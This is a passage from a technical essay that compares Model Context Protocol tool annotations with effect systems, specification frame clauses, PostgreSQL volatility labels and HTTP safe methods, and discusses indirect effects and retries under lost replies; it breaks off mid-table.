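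Their system also masks effects that no other code could observe. If a function builds its answer in a temporary list, it writes to memory, but the compiler drops that write from the function's effect if nothing outside the function can reach the list. Under this rule, a read that fills a cache also counts as a write if the next call will consult that cache.

Despite this precision, few working programmers have written an effect declaration. Talpin and Jouvelot's *Polymorphic type region and effect inference* describes how to reconstruct types and effects automatically, so the compiler can do much of the work. Yet Rytz, Odersky and Haller, in *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, could name only one effect system in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions. A Java method must list any errors of certain kinds that it may raise, and the compiler rejects a method that leaves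 one out. The list doesn't cover the method's effects on memory.

Rytz and colleagues blame verbosity, especially in functions whose effect depends on an argument. A function that applies an operation f to every ticket is read-only if f is, and deletes tickets if f does. Its declaration therefore needs a variable for f's effect. MCP has no such variable, so `execute_sql` has to carry the label that fits the most destructive query it could run.

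### Listing what a procedure may modify

In a type-and-effect system, the compiler derives the effects. In formal specification, a person writes them down first, and a program or a mathematical proof then shows whether the code complies. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which the procedure guarantees afterwards. A procedure that closes a ticket might have the precondition that the ticket exists and the postcondition that its status is "closed".

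A procedure that closes the ticket and erases every comment in the tracker satisfies this specification because, as in the telephone example, the specification doesn't determine what stays true. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, identified this as the frame problem and traced long, awkward specifications to the lack of a good way to express that a procedure changes only what it has to.

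The obvious remedy, adding "and nothing else changes" to each procedure's specification, causes trouble when programmers extend one procedure to make another. Suppose a company adds `close_urgent`, which closes a ticket and notifies the customer, and wants it to satisfy the specification of the ordinary procedure. If that specification allows only the status to change, the new procedure violates it.

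Borgida and colleagues instead adapted the axioms behind Reiter's solution of four years earlier. Each axiom lists the possible causes of a change to one fact, so no procedure needs a list of everything it leaves unchanged. Writing the axioms also reminds the specifier of effects missing from the individual specifications, which is useful because an omitted effect does a lot of harm in Reiter's method.

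In practice, most specification languages use a list attached to the procedure. The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying Java programs, calls it the `assignable` clause:

```java
//@ requires t != null;
//@ assignable t.status;
//@ ensures t.status == CLOSED;
void close(Ticket t) { ... }
```

The second line lets the method assign to the status of ticket t and to no other memory location that existed before the call. This one line gives a frame axiom for the comment, the billing and everything else the program stores. A method that changes nothing gets `assignable \nothing`. A full specification without an `assignable` clause defaults to `\everything`, which is as cautious as MCP's defaults.

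A verification tool such as OpenJML or KeY checks the clause against each assignment in the method's body and against the clause of each method the body calls. If `close` calls a method whose clause permits changes to the billing, verification fails because the clause of `close` doesn't permit them. The tool checks one method at a time, but this is enough to catch forbidden writes at any depth of calls. Programmers who call `close` can then rely on its clause without inspecting the body.

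All this depends on somebody running the tool. JML specifications are comments in the Java source, which the ordinary Java compiler skips, so a false `assignable` clause in an unverified program causes no error. The clause misleads programmers who read it, and a tool that assumes it is true while verifying other methods may "prove" false statements about them.

### The frame rule

Separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000, needs no separate list of modifiable locations. Its specifications are triples of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if P holds before program C runs, then Q holds afterwards. The expression s ↦ v means that the memory cell at address s contains v, and describes only that cell. P ∗ R means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other R.

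The frame rule then reads:

{P} C {Q}
─────────────
{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The lower line follows from the upper for any R, as long as C does not assign to a program variable that R mentions. The rule is sound because a triple in this logic holds only if C can run without touching any existing memory cell that P does not describe. The precondition P therefore describes all the existing memory that C may use.

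Let s be the address of the ticket's status and c the address of its comment, and write [s] for the contents of the cell at s. Closing the ticket satisfies a triple about one cell:

{s ↦ "open"} [s] := "closed" {s ↦ "closed"}

Taking c ↦ "Refund sent" for R, the frame rule gives:

{s ↦ "open" ∗ c ↦ "Refund sent"} [s] := "closed" {s ↦ "closed" ∗ c ↦ "Refund sent"}

Closing the ticket leaves the comment unchanged. This is the frame axiom for `close_ticket` and the comment, but nobody had to write it, and the same step works for every other cell in memory. The symbol ∗ is needed because it requires s and c to be different cells. With an ordinary "and", they could be two names for the same cell, and closing the ticket would then overwrite the comment.

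A false specification has no proof in this logic. But like the `assignable` clause, the frame rule applies to the memory of a program whose code somebody can examine. It does not cover an e-mail to the customer unless the specifier models the mail system as part of the state.

### PostgreSQL's volatility labels

The database PostgreSQL comes much closer to MCP's situation. Its users can write their own functions and call them in queries. PostgreSQL's *Function Optimization Information* describes such a function as a "black box" to the system by default. The function's author can supply some of the missing information in labels, the most important of which is the volatility category. The manual page *Function Volatility Categories* calls this category "a promise to the optimizer", the component that looks for the fastest way to run a query.

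| Label | May change the database | Same arguments, same result | What the optimizer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLATILE (default) | yes | no guarantee | assume nothing, and run the function at every row that needs it |
| STABLE | no | within one statement | replace several calls with one |
| IMMUTABLE | no | forever | compute the result in advance if the arguments are constants |

The labels cover both what a function changes and what its result depends on. A function that returns a random number changes nothing in the user's data but still has to be labeled VOLATILE, because a second call can return a different number. MCP's annotations don't cover what a result depends on, so an agent can't tell from a read-only label whether the status it read a minute ago is still current.

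The optimizer relies on the label without checking it, so a false label can produce wrong answers. The manual warns about functions whose results depend on a configuration setting such as the time zone. Suppose a function returns the calendar date on which a ticket was closed. For a ticket closed at 23:30 London time on 3 March, it returns 3 March if the time zone is set to London and 4 March if it is set to Berlin. If the function's author has labelled it IMMUTABLE, the database may compute the date once, store it in a saved query plan, and keep using it after the setting has changed. The user then gets the wrong date without an error message.

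PostgreSQL does check part of the promise. It allows no SQL command except `SELECT`, which reads data, in functions labelled STABLE or IMMUTABLE. According to an older edition of the manual page *Function Volatility Categories*, releases before 8.0 did not enforce this rule. PostgreSQL checks the function when it runs, not when it is defined. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the database accepts the definition of a mislabelled function that creates a table and raises an error only when the function is first called.

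The manual also points out a hole. A STABLE function may call a VOLATILE one, and the VOLATILE one may write:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION log_access(id int) RETURNS void AS $$
  INSERT INTO access_log VALUES ($1);
$$ LANGUAGE sql VOLATILE;

CREATE FUNCTION read_status(id int) RETURNS text AS $$
  SELECT log_access($1);
  SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE tickets.id = $1;
$$ LANGUAGE sql STABLE;
```

The second function consists of two `SELECT` commands and passes the test, but each time it runs, the first function adds a row to the access log. If the optimizer replaces two calls to `read_status` with one, the log shows one access instead of two. The STABLE function also reads from a snapshot of the database taken when the query began, so it does not find the row that its own call has just added.

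A JML tool would have caught this, because it compares the declarations of caller and callee. PostgreSQL could often do the same, since it stores the label of every function. But it labels a function VOLATILE by default. This cautious default is safe when the author hasn't chosen a label, but it makes the label useless for checking other functions, and a strict rule would presumably reject many harmless ones.

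The `SELECT` rule does not catch every write. It applies to functions in SQL and the procedural languages but not to those written in C, and no category covers changes outside the database, such as a file that a function writes to disk. PostgreSQL also allows an IMMUTABLE function to read a table, although the function's result goes stale when the table changes. Yugabyte's *Alterable function-only attributes*, part of the documentation of a database built on PostgreSQL, says that the system cannot detect whether a function's declaration is true, and that an author who makes a false one "is asking for wrong results".

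### Safe methods in HTTP

Every web request specifies a method. GET requests a page, POST submits data for processing, PUT replaces what is stored at an address, and DELETE removes it. RFC 9110, the current standard for HTTP, defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe, and those four plus PUT and DELETE as idempotent. POST is neither. The standard distinguishes safe methods from the rest so that software can follow links on its own, for example to build a search index or to load pages before the user asks for them.

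A request is "safe", or "essentially read-only", if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The server may still change things, and the standard gives two examples. Most servers log each request, and the request still counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. A request sent by clicking on an advertisement is also safe, although it typically costs the advertiser money.

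The working group that wrote the standard knew that this distinction would be hard to draw. In a 1995 message to the group, Shel Kaphan defined a "side effect" as a change that users can detect in the server's later behaviour, which excludes log entries. He added that the distinction would always be "somewhat fuzzy", because someone could write a program that makes payments based on the contents of a log file. A safe method is therefore read-only in a lenient sense, and MCP's label can also be read that way.

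HTTP is more definite about responsibility. Users cannot be held accountable for the side effects of a safe request, because they did not ask for those effects. This principle was already in HTTP/1.0, as the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* shows. If an address such as `page?do=delete` triggers a deletion, RFC 9110 requires the resource owner to block the action when the request uses a safe method. The protocol does not check whether the owner has done so.

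Unlike an MCP annotation, an HTTP method applies to a single request, so the same address can have a harmless GET and a destructive DELETE. But HTTP long had a problem similar to that of `execute_sql`, because a search too complex to fit in a web address had to be sent by POST, and other software then had to treat it as a possible change. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a method for such searches in June 2026. According to a 2025 draft of the standard (IETF, *The HTTP QUERY Method*, 2025), a QUERY request carries its input in the body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe and idempotent. An agent that uses `execute_sql` to count rows has no equivalent way to mark the call as a read.

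### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of the Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. The next day, users of Backpack, a new web application for organizing personal information, reported that their pages were disappearing. Jason Fried, president of 37signals, the company behind Backpack, explained the cause in a post on the company's blog, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). He wrote that the Accelerator was in effect "clicking every link on the page", including links labelled "delete this".

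Backpack's delete links sent GET requests, the method that the standard reserves for retrieval. A script in the page asked users to confirm each deletion, but the Accelerator requested the link's address directly without running the script. *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports that users of Backpack and of Basecamp, another 37signals product, complained of deleted accounts. The company blocked the Accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. A commenter on Fried's post had also lost sales leads from a company database, and a programmer told Hicks that a web mail service kept logging him out, apparently because the Accelerator followed the sign-out link.

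The links had been mislabelled all along, but this had mostly not mattered. People who clicked on them relied on the words "delete this" and the confirmation box. Search engines follow links automatically, but they could not get past the login page that protected the destructive ones. The mislabelling became dangerous with the Accelerator, which acted on the GET label alone. It ran on the user's own computer, inside the user's session, and fetched whatever the user could reach.

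There had been at least one warning. Commenters on Heinemeier Hansson's post *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* remembered that search engines had damaged pages in Instiki, a wiki program open to the public, by following its "revert" links.

Google had not relied entirely on the label either. Marissa Mayer, the company's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the Accelerator skipped links containing a question mark because they often perform actions such as deletion. A link such as `/page/destroy/12` has no question mark, so it would pass that filter. Mayer conceded that the assumption might be wrong and that Google might have to redesign the program.

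The argument over blame centered on the HTTP standard of the time, which stated that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that in internet standards this phrase allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, argued that many applications had treated the protection of a login as such a reason, and called on Google to recall the product. Most of those who replied sided with Google. One of them quoted Willison, who had since changed his mind, reasoning that a login had never been adequate protection because a malicious website could trigger the same links in a logged-in user's browser.

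The critics of 37signals had the better case on the wording of the standard, and Fried acknowledged to Hicks that deletion should have used buttons, which can send POST requests. But he also thought Google should have planned for the web as it was, where plenty of sites broke the rule. His point is hard to dismiss, since knowing who was at fault didn't restore the deleted pages. According to Bicking's *Google at it again*, a later version of the Accelerator followed delete links again.

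Even requests that met the standard's definition of "safe" could do some harm. Gruber (2005) complained that prefetching would ruin websites' visitor statistics, because they would count pages that no person had opened. Those statistics came from log entries, which the definition leaves out.

### How MCP annotations compare

| Declaration | Checked or promised | Scope named | Code visible to the checker |
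|---|---|---|---|
| Type-and-effect systems | checked by the compiler | yes, memory regions | yes |
| `assignable` clauses, frame rule | checked, if someone runs a tool or writes a proof | yes, memory locations | yes |
| PostgreSQL volatility | partly checked, otherwise promised | no | yes for SQL, no for compiled C |
| HTTP safe methods | promised | no, although each request names an address | no |
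| MCP annotations | promised | no | usually no |

A named scope matters most for operations that change something. With PostgreSQL's VOLATILE, HTTP's POST or MCP's destructive label, the reader has to assume that anything might have changed. `assignable t.status` allows a change to `t.status` and rules out changes to anything else. Tools can have such declarations too. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) explicitly borrows from type-and-effect systems to list the resources that each tool in its test environment reads and writes.

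A programmer who calls a verified Java method can rely on its `assignable` clause without seeing the body, because a tool has already compared the two. An MCP server's author could run a similar check on the server's code, but the client couldn't tell from the four fields whether the author had done so.

MCP annotations most closely resemble HTTP's safe methods, but the two assign responsibility differently. HTTP requires the owner of a resource to keep safe requests harmless, and a browser may rely on this with any website. MCP gives hosts no comparable assurance. When Google's program deleted people's pages, Google could at least cite the HTTP standard in its defence, whereas a host that ran a mislabelled tool from an untrusted server without asking the user would have no similar rule to cite.

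## Indirect effects that a correct annotation leaves out

The third premise of the substitution argument is that a tool's annotations cover all the changes that matter. So far, each of the tracker's tools has changed only what its own code changes. Real trackers seldom stay that simple, because the companies that use them add automatic rules. Suppose the company sets up two:

1. When someone closes a ticket, the tracker e-mails the customer.
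2. When someone closes the last open ticket of a milestone (a group of tickets that staff have to finish before a new version), the tracker schedules the release.

The code of `close_ticket` hasn't changed, and its only direct effect is to close the ticket. But if the customer has not been notified yet, a call now changes two or three facts in total, depending on the state of the milestone.

### From the direct effect to the total effect

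Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gave a procedure for working out such totals. It uses rules of the form "this change causes that change if a condition holds". The company's two rules become:

¬Open causes Notified if Exists

¬Open causes Scheduled if Exists ∧ ¬Others

The new fact Others means that another ticket in the milestone is open. The condition Exists excludes deleted tickets, because deleting a ticket also makes Open false and the company's rules concern only closing.

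The procedure first applies the direct effect, as STRIPS would, but treats the result as provisional. It then tracks the current state and a list of the effects so far. A rule applies if its cause is on the list, its condition holds in the current state, and the fact it changes does not yet have the new value. Each application changes one fact and adds that change to the list.

Take an open ticket with a comment, whose hours are billed. The customer has not been notified, no release is scheduled, and no other ticket in the milestone is open:

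| Step | What happens | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the call closes the ticket | ¬Open |
| 1 | the e-mail rule applies | ¬Open, Notified |
| 2 | the release rule applies | ¬Open, Notified, Scheduled |
| 3 | no rule applies any more | ¬Open, Notified, Scheduled |

The last list is the closure of the direct effect under the rules, which is the smallest set containing the direct effect and everything the rules add to it. Applying the release rule before the e-mail rule gives the same result. If another ticket in the milestone is still open, the release rule never applies and the total is two. The total is also two if the release was already scheduled.

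The list of effects is necessary because the same provisional state can require different outcomes. In Thielscher's example, a spring joins two switches so that only one can be closed at a time. If someone closes one while the other is closed, the other springs open. The provisional state has both switches closed, so it does not show which one the person moved.

For the release, the computation comes down to one formula:

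Scheduled(do(`close_ticket`, s)) ≡ Scheduled(s) ∨ ¬Others(s)

After a call to `close_ticket`, a release is scheduled if it already was or if no other ticket in the milestone was open. The tracker had ten frame axioms for this call. The release rule contradicts the axiom that an unscheduled release stays unscheduled, and the e-mail rule contradicts the axiom that a customer who has not been notified stays that way. The other eight still hold.

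These errors affect the plan to add a comment and then close the ticket. An agent that reasons from the old axioms concludes that the customer has heard nothing. It may then write to the customer, who receives two messages about the same ticket. If the ticket was the last one open, the agent has also scheduled a release, though it was only meant to tidy up.

### An honest label that misleads

Suppose a software vendor wrote the tracker's tools, and an administrator at the company later added the two rules. The vendor's developer labels `close_ticket` as destructive, idempotent and closed-world because its code overwrites one status field in the tracker's own database. The developer is not hiding anything, and each label correctly describes the code.

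The rules don't contradict the destructive label, since that label rules out nothing. The idempotent label also holds, because a second call finds the ticket already closed and triggers neither rule. The closed-world label is misleading, because an agent could reasonably conclude from it that a call has no effect outside the tracker, but the customer receives an e-mail. The label is false if the tool "interacts" with everyone the tracker contacts as a result of the call, but the MCP schema doesn't specify whether it does.

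A local rule can also undermine a non-destructive label. Many help desks automatically reopen a closed ticket when someone comments on it. The code for `add_comment` only adds a comment, so the developer labels the tool additive. Under the reopening rule, calling the tool on a closed ticket also overwrites the ticket's status.

The developer could avoid the problem by labelling each tool for the worst possible installation. But almost any change in a tracker will trigger an e-mail, a deletion or a payment at some company, so every tool that changes anything would be labelled destructive, not idempotent and open-world, which is how a tool with no annotations is treated.

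### How one call sets off others

A tool can indirectly affect things outside its own code in several ways, and in most of them someone other than the tool's author decides what happens.

A database can respond to one change by automatically making others. A foreign key is a rule that a row in one table must refer to an existing row in another. In the PostgreSQL manual's example of a shop, each line of an order refers to an order and a product. The database designer can specify that deleting an order also deletes its lines. A tool that deletes one order then also removes rows from a table that doesn't appear in its code. Designers can also attach triggers, functions that the database runs whenever a table changes.

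Many web services send each other webhooks, which are automatic messages about events such as a new order or a change to a program. On the code-hosting site GitHub, adding new code to a project can start a build pipeline, a set of automatic steps that test the code and often install it on the company's servers. The tool that uploads the code only adds a new version to the project's history, but the pipeline may then replace the website that customers are using.

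Reading can have indirect effects too. Under IMAP, a standard protocol for retrieving e-mail from a server, fetching the text of a message normally marks it as read unless the program uses a form of the command called "peek". An agent that searches an inbox for an invoice can therefore leave the owner unable to tell which messages are new. Access logs also record reads, and HTTP allows this even for the methods it defines as safe.

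Other reads cost money. Under pay-per-query pricing, Google's BigQuery charges for the amount of data a query processes. On an ordinary table, asking for only the first ten rows does not lower the charge, because BigQuery still reads the chosen columns in full. A query tool that can only read data would be correctly labeled read-only, but an agent exploring a large table with it could still run up a considerable bill. Similarly, when a service has a quota, each call uses up part of it.

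People who react to a call are the hardest to predict. Trofimov and Novikov include this case in their catalogue of inconsistent outcomes as anomaly A8, "phantom compensation". Their example is constructed and has five steps:

1. An agent sends a supplier an offer.
2. The supplier sees the offer and acts on it.
3. The agent withdraws the offer.
4. The withdrawal succeeds, so the offer no longer stands.
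5. The supplier's action remains.

If the supplier has already bought material for the job, for instance, it still has that material after the offer is cancelled. The agent's own effects are all accounted for, since it made one offer and cancelled it. The agent's software did not make the purchase, cannot reverse it and may never detect it. The offer can also prompt a reaction from another company's agent, which may act before any person notices the offer.

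Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general remedy is to prevent outside reactions by controlling when outsiders can see an effect. None of the six agent systems they compare controls outside reactions, and no MCP annotation indicates whether a tool allows such control. Prevention also has limits, since an agent that negotiates for a user cannot hold back an offer until the outcome is certain when it has to send the offer to find out how the other side will respond.

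| Route | Who decides what follows | Where an agent might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading deletes and triggers | the database's designer | the table definitions, if it may read them |
| Webhooks and build pipelines | the project's administrators | files in the project, or settings that often only administrators see |
| Read receipts and access logs | the protocol or the service's operator | technical documentation |
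| Quotas and charges | the service provider | the price list or contract |
| People who react | those people | nowhere, before the call |

An agent with enough access and patience could look up much of this, but none of it is in the annotations.

### What classical AI did about indirect effects

The most straightforward solution is to add every indirect effect to an action's own description, but this soon becomes unmanageable. Lin (2011) gives an example from programming in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*. In a large program, it is hard to list everything that changes when one pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) gets a new value, even though the changes follow from a simple principle that all pointers to the same location must have equal values.

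Thielscher calculated how large such lists can grow. In the example, n electric circuits share one switch, and each also has its own switch and bulb. A bulb is lit if both switches in its circuit are closed. A complete description of the shared switch needs a separate entry for each combination of switch positions, which makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Linking changes in switches to changes in bulbs takes only 4n rules, or 40 for ten circuits.

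Researchers therefore separated the actions from the general rules of the domain. At first, they wrote those rules as domain constraints, which are formulas that hold in every possible state. For the release, the constraint would be:

Exists ∧ ¬Open ∧ ¬Others → Scheduled

Closing the last open ticket violates this constraint until something else changes. Either scheduling a release or reopening another ticket would satisfy it again. Each repair changes one fact, so choosing the smallest change doesn't determine which one should happen. Thielscher's circuits have the same problem. If the second switch is closed and someone closes the first, the circuit's constraint is satisfied whether the bulb lights up or the second switch jumps open.

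People reject the second outcome because they know what causes what, and a constraint does not contain that information. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added it with a new expression, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fact p to have the truth value v in situation s. Direct effects can be written with an action as the cause, as when loading a gun causes it to be loaded, and indirect effects with another fact as the cause, as when a switch in the "up" position causes a lamp to be on.

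Earlier work had treated an indirect effect as any further change that an action implies. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) required that the action cause the change. Its causal rules work in one direction only. For example, being dead causes a turkey not to walk, but making a turkey walk does not cause it to be alive.

They then defined which states can follow an action. Let S be the old state, E the direct effect and S′ a candidate for the new state. The candidate is acceptable if it satisfies this equation:

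S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢ L}

The right-hand side collects every statement L that one can derive, using the causal rules, from the direct effect and the facts that did not change. If this yields precisely the candidate state, each change in it has a cause. Three candidates for closing the last open ticket show how the test works:

| Candidate state after the call | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| customer notified, release scheduled | accepted: the rules give both changes |
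| customer notified, another ticket reopened | rejected: no rule gives the reopening |
| nothing changed except the ticket's status | rejected: the rules give a notification, which contradicts the candidate |

Thielscher's step-by-step procedure reaches the same state as the first row. It can also generate its causal rules automatically from the constraints if someone specifies which facts can influence which. For the tracker, they would specify that a ticket's status can influence the release but not the status of other tickets.

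A chain of effects also needs a cutoff. In Thielscher's deliberately absurd example, flipping a switch turns off a light, someone stumbles into a chair in the dark, and the chair falls into a television, which implodes and triggers a fire alarm. As a rough guide, Thielscher suggests counting everything that happens before anyone has a chance to intervene. By this standard, the e-mail and the scheduling of the release are effects of the call to `close_ticket`, but the release itself, a week later, is not, because somebody could still cancel it.

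### Why a fixed label cannot do the same

All these theories keep the rules separate from the actions, which Lin counts as an advantage because the same rule then works for every action. Suppose the administrator changes the release rule to apply whenever a milestone has no open tickets left, for any reason. Deleting the last open ticket now also schedules a release. In a causal theory, editing that one rule is enough to derive the new effect of `delete_ticket`. With annotations, the effects of `delete_ticket` change without anyone touching its code or label, and its author doesn't know.

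Two companies can share a constraint, such as a rule that every closed ticket must be billed, and still get different effects. When an agent tries to close an unbilled ticket, one company's tracker bills the hours automatically, while the other's refuses to close it. McCain and Turner discuss a similar example about an emperor who allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. If the second block is already yellow, painting the first yellow could be impossible, or, absurdly, it could make the second lose its colour. They write the two readings as different causal rules, and the constraint alone does not determine which applies. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) makes the same point. Its method derives indirect effects without a list of them, but whether to repair a violated constraint or refuse the action remains "a domain policy".

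A server could partly solve this problem by generating its labels for each installation. When a host requests the list of tools, the tracker's server could check the administrator's rules and mark `close_ticket` as open-world only where an e-mail rule exists. This would help with rules stored in the tracker, but it would not account for the supplier or for a webhook that sets off further changes in another company's system.

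The effect of closing a ticket would also still depend on how many others are open. An agent planning several steps needs to know this, because closing the first nine of ten tickets is routine, but closing the tenth commits the company to a release.

### Whether language models fill the gap

A language model might guess some of these effects without a label, since many ticket trackers e-mail customers. Two studies tested the more basic ability to follow indirect effects in small artificial worlds, and found that models often made mistakes.

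*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) takes standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and adds rules that create indirect effects. Under one rule, a block is "stable" if it is on the table and clear (no other block is on top of it). Moving one block can therefore change whether another is clear, and so whether it is stable. Some chains of effects are four levels long. The models tested received all the rules in the prompt.

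When they had to list the resulting facts themselves, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no question correctly and its reasoning model o1-preview answered 7 of 38 (18.4%). On true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50%, GPT-4o scored between 57% and 81%, depending on the number of actions. GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects altogether. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had seen the original problems in training and recalled their usual effects instead of applying the added rules. An agent could similarly assume that a customized tracker works like the ones described online.

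*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tests a method that resembles the step-by-step computation above. A model first extracts the starting state and the actions from the question, then works out the new state after each action in a separate call, and answers the question from the last state in a final call. This often helped considerably. In a planning domain called Mystery, for example, DeepSeek-V3 went from 52% to 100% on questions about the effects of actions. But in a domain where a robot visits places on a grid, GPT-4o fell from 80% to 53% on questions about the complete state.

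Among the remaining errors, Wu and Liu found that models sometimes updated the object an action was about but did not update the other objects it affected. For example, when an action moved a block from the top of another block to the table, a model marked the moved block as clear but not the block that had been under it. Models also sometimes changed the state of unrelated objects, which is a failure to apply a frame axiom. Wu and Liu describe these errors but do not count them.

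Both studies are weak evidence about current agents. They tested models released in 2024, which newer ones far surpass. *ActionReasoningBench* had few questions about indirect effects, and Wu and Liu found wrong answers in its answer key. A current model given the tracker's two rules would very probably apply them correctly. But reasoning cannot reveal a rule that appears in neither the tool's definition nor the model's other information. The models in these tests were given the rules, but an agent using MCP often isn't.

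### Side effects that nobody minds

A defender of annotations could reply that these indirect effects are mostly harmless or even welcome. The company set up the e-mail rule because it wants customers to know when their tickets are closed. An employee who clicks "close" triggers the same e-mail, and nobody thinks the button needs a warning. Also, the read-only label is useful only if trivial changes such as log entries don't count.

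Much of this is right, but the employee knows about the e-mail and will not write a second one, while the agent may not know. Research on programming strongly supports the general point about harmless effects, because insisting on strict purity (no side effects, or almost none) turned out to be impractical there. Naumann points out in *Observational Purity and Encapsulation* that many library functions one would expect to be pure modify stored data. Java's function for comparing two texts is one of them. JML, the specification language with the `assignable` clause, therefore provided duplicate, pure versions of such functions, which Naumann calls "awkward at best".

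Barnett, Naumann and colleagues (2006), in *Allowing State Changes in Specifications*, proposed a more lenient standard. A function is observationally pure if its callers cannot observe its side effects. Their main example is a function that stores each result in a private cache to avoid computing it again. The cache changes, but a caller gets the same answer whether the result is stored or newly computed. A function that writes to a log file also qualifies, as long as the rest of the program does not read the file. The paper leaves out memory use and power consumption.

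Under this standard, `get_ticket` is observationally pure and deserves its read-only label if its cached copy is always up to date and nothing else exposes the cache. The call doesn't qualify if an earlier read can cause the agent to receive an outdated copy.

The same research shows that such a verdict can become false even if nobody changes the function. Barnett and colleagues add a small function, `leak`, which returns the number of entries in the cache. Calling the original function before `leak` now changes what `leak` returns, so the side effect has become observable. Naumann therefore treats observational purity as a property of a whole module, unlike strict purity, which is a property of a single procedure. Observational purity depends on the other procedures neither exposing the hidden data nor interfering with it. In the tracker, a hidden count of how often each ticket has been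 read is harmless until the vendor adds a tool that lists the most-read tickets.

What counts as an observation also matters. *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (2019) considers only return values. It calls a procedure observationally pure if the same argument always gives the same result, whatever happens between calls. Its example is a procedure that calculates factorials and stores the last one. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a procedure that calculates a factorial and e-mails a customer each time. It would exclude `get_ticket`, because the result changes when someone edits the ticket. The definition suits reasoning about a program's results, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which tools an agent may call without permission.

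For a tool, the natural adaptation is to call it read-only with respect to certain observers if none of them could ever find out whether the call took place. The answer then varies with the side effect and the observer:

| Side effect of `get_ticket` | Who could notice it |
|---|---|
| a cached copy that is always up to date | nobody |
| a line in the access log | security staff |
| a "last viewed" time on the ticket | colleagues, and perhaps the customer |
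| one request less in the daily quota | the agent, once the quota runs out |
| a small charge | whoever pays the bill |

In a program, the observers are other pieces of code. If the author of a class declares a field private, the compiler prevents code outside the class from reading it directly. A tool's observers include people and systems that its author has never heard of. An access log is harmless to most users, but not to an employee whose agent sets off an investigation by opening a colleague's personnel file. The charge is a use of resources. Barnett and colleagues could safely ignore resource use, but it matters to a customer with a fixed budget.

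A tool's author can therefore decide which side effects to ignore only when the author controls everything that could expose them, as with the tracker's private cache. For logs, quotas and automatic e-mails, the decision requires knowing the particular installation and the task. The company's administrator knows that customers are notified of every closed ticket, and the user knows whether that matters today. The server supplies the four annotations, and there is no field where the administrator or the user can record this knowledge.

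## The idempotent annotation and the decision to retry

So far, the agent has always known that its call took place, but not what else had changed. When a network loses messages, the agent may not know whether its call changed anything at all. Suppose it calls `add_comment` to tell a customer that a refund is on its way, and the host reports a timeout instead of a result. The agent would see the same error message in each of three cases: the request never reached the server, so there is no comment; the server added the comment, but its reply got lost; or the request is stuck in a queue, and the comment will appear in a minute.

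MCP leaves this to the developers of servers and hosts. Before July 2026, a client could reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. The current revision removed that option. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new request ID. The server therefore can't recognise the repeat by its ID. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but it only "should" stop working, and by then it may have finished. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide, warns that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it entirely.

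### Two histories without a common safe action

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal statement of the agent's problem. Let h be a history of what has happened in the world, Γ(h) what the agent can observe of it through the tool's interface, and A(h) the set of next actions that are safe after h, given the task. The agent is stuck if there are two histories for which:

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

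In words, the histories look the same but have no safe next action in common. For a task that calls for exactly one comment, they might be:

| History | Repeat the call | Move on |
|---|---|---|
| h: comment added, reply lost | unsafe: two comments | safe |
| h′: request never arrived | safe | unsafe: no comment |

No model can guarantee the right choice, because it receives the same observation in both histories, though a better model may guess more accurately which one occurred.

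An interface can solve this in two ways. It can provide evidence that distinguishes the histories, so that Γ(h) and Γ(h′) differ, or it can make one action safe in both, as idempotence does. If the call was `close_ticket`, repeating it closes the ticket in h′ and changes nothing in h, so the agent can repeat the call without finding out which history was real.

The tracker also offers `get_ticket`, which is safe to call in both histories and may show whether the comment is there before the agent retries. But Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking first is not always enough. Suppose that whenever a request gets lost, the agent completes the task within ten minutes. It must then repeat the call at some point in those ten minutes, however often it checks beforehand. If the request is instead stuck in a queue for 20 minutes, every check in the first ten minutes shows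 the same ticket without the comment, so the agent again repeats the call. When the original request gets through, the ticket has two comments.

The agent could avoid this if it knew Δ, the longest time a request can remain in progress. It would wait for Δ, plus any delay before new data becomes visible, and then check. But Li points out that few services document such a limit.

### Three wrong reactions

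Three of the eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov describe result from acting on an unknown outcome. In their example, an agent calls `pay_invoice` and receives no acknowledgement. Its software can react in three ways, each of which can go wrong:

| Reaction | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| pay again | A1, duplicated effect: the invoice is paid twice | correct |
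| assume success and complete the order | correct | A2, missing effect: the order is complete but unpaid |
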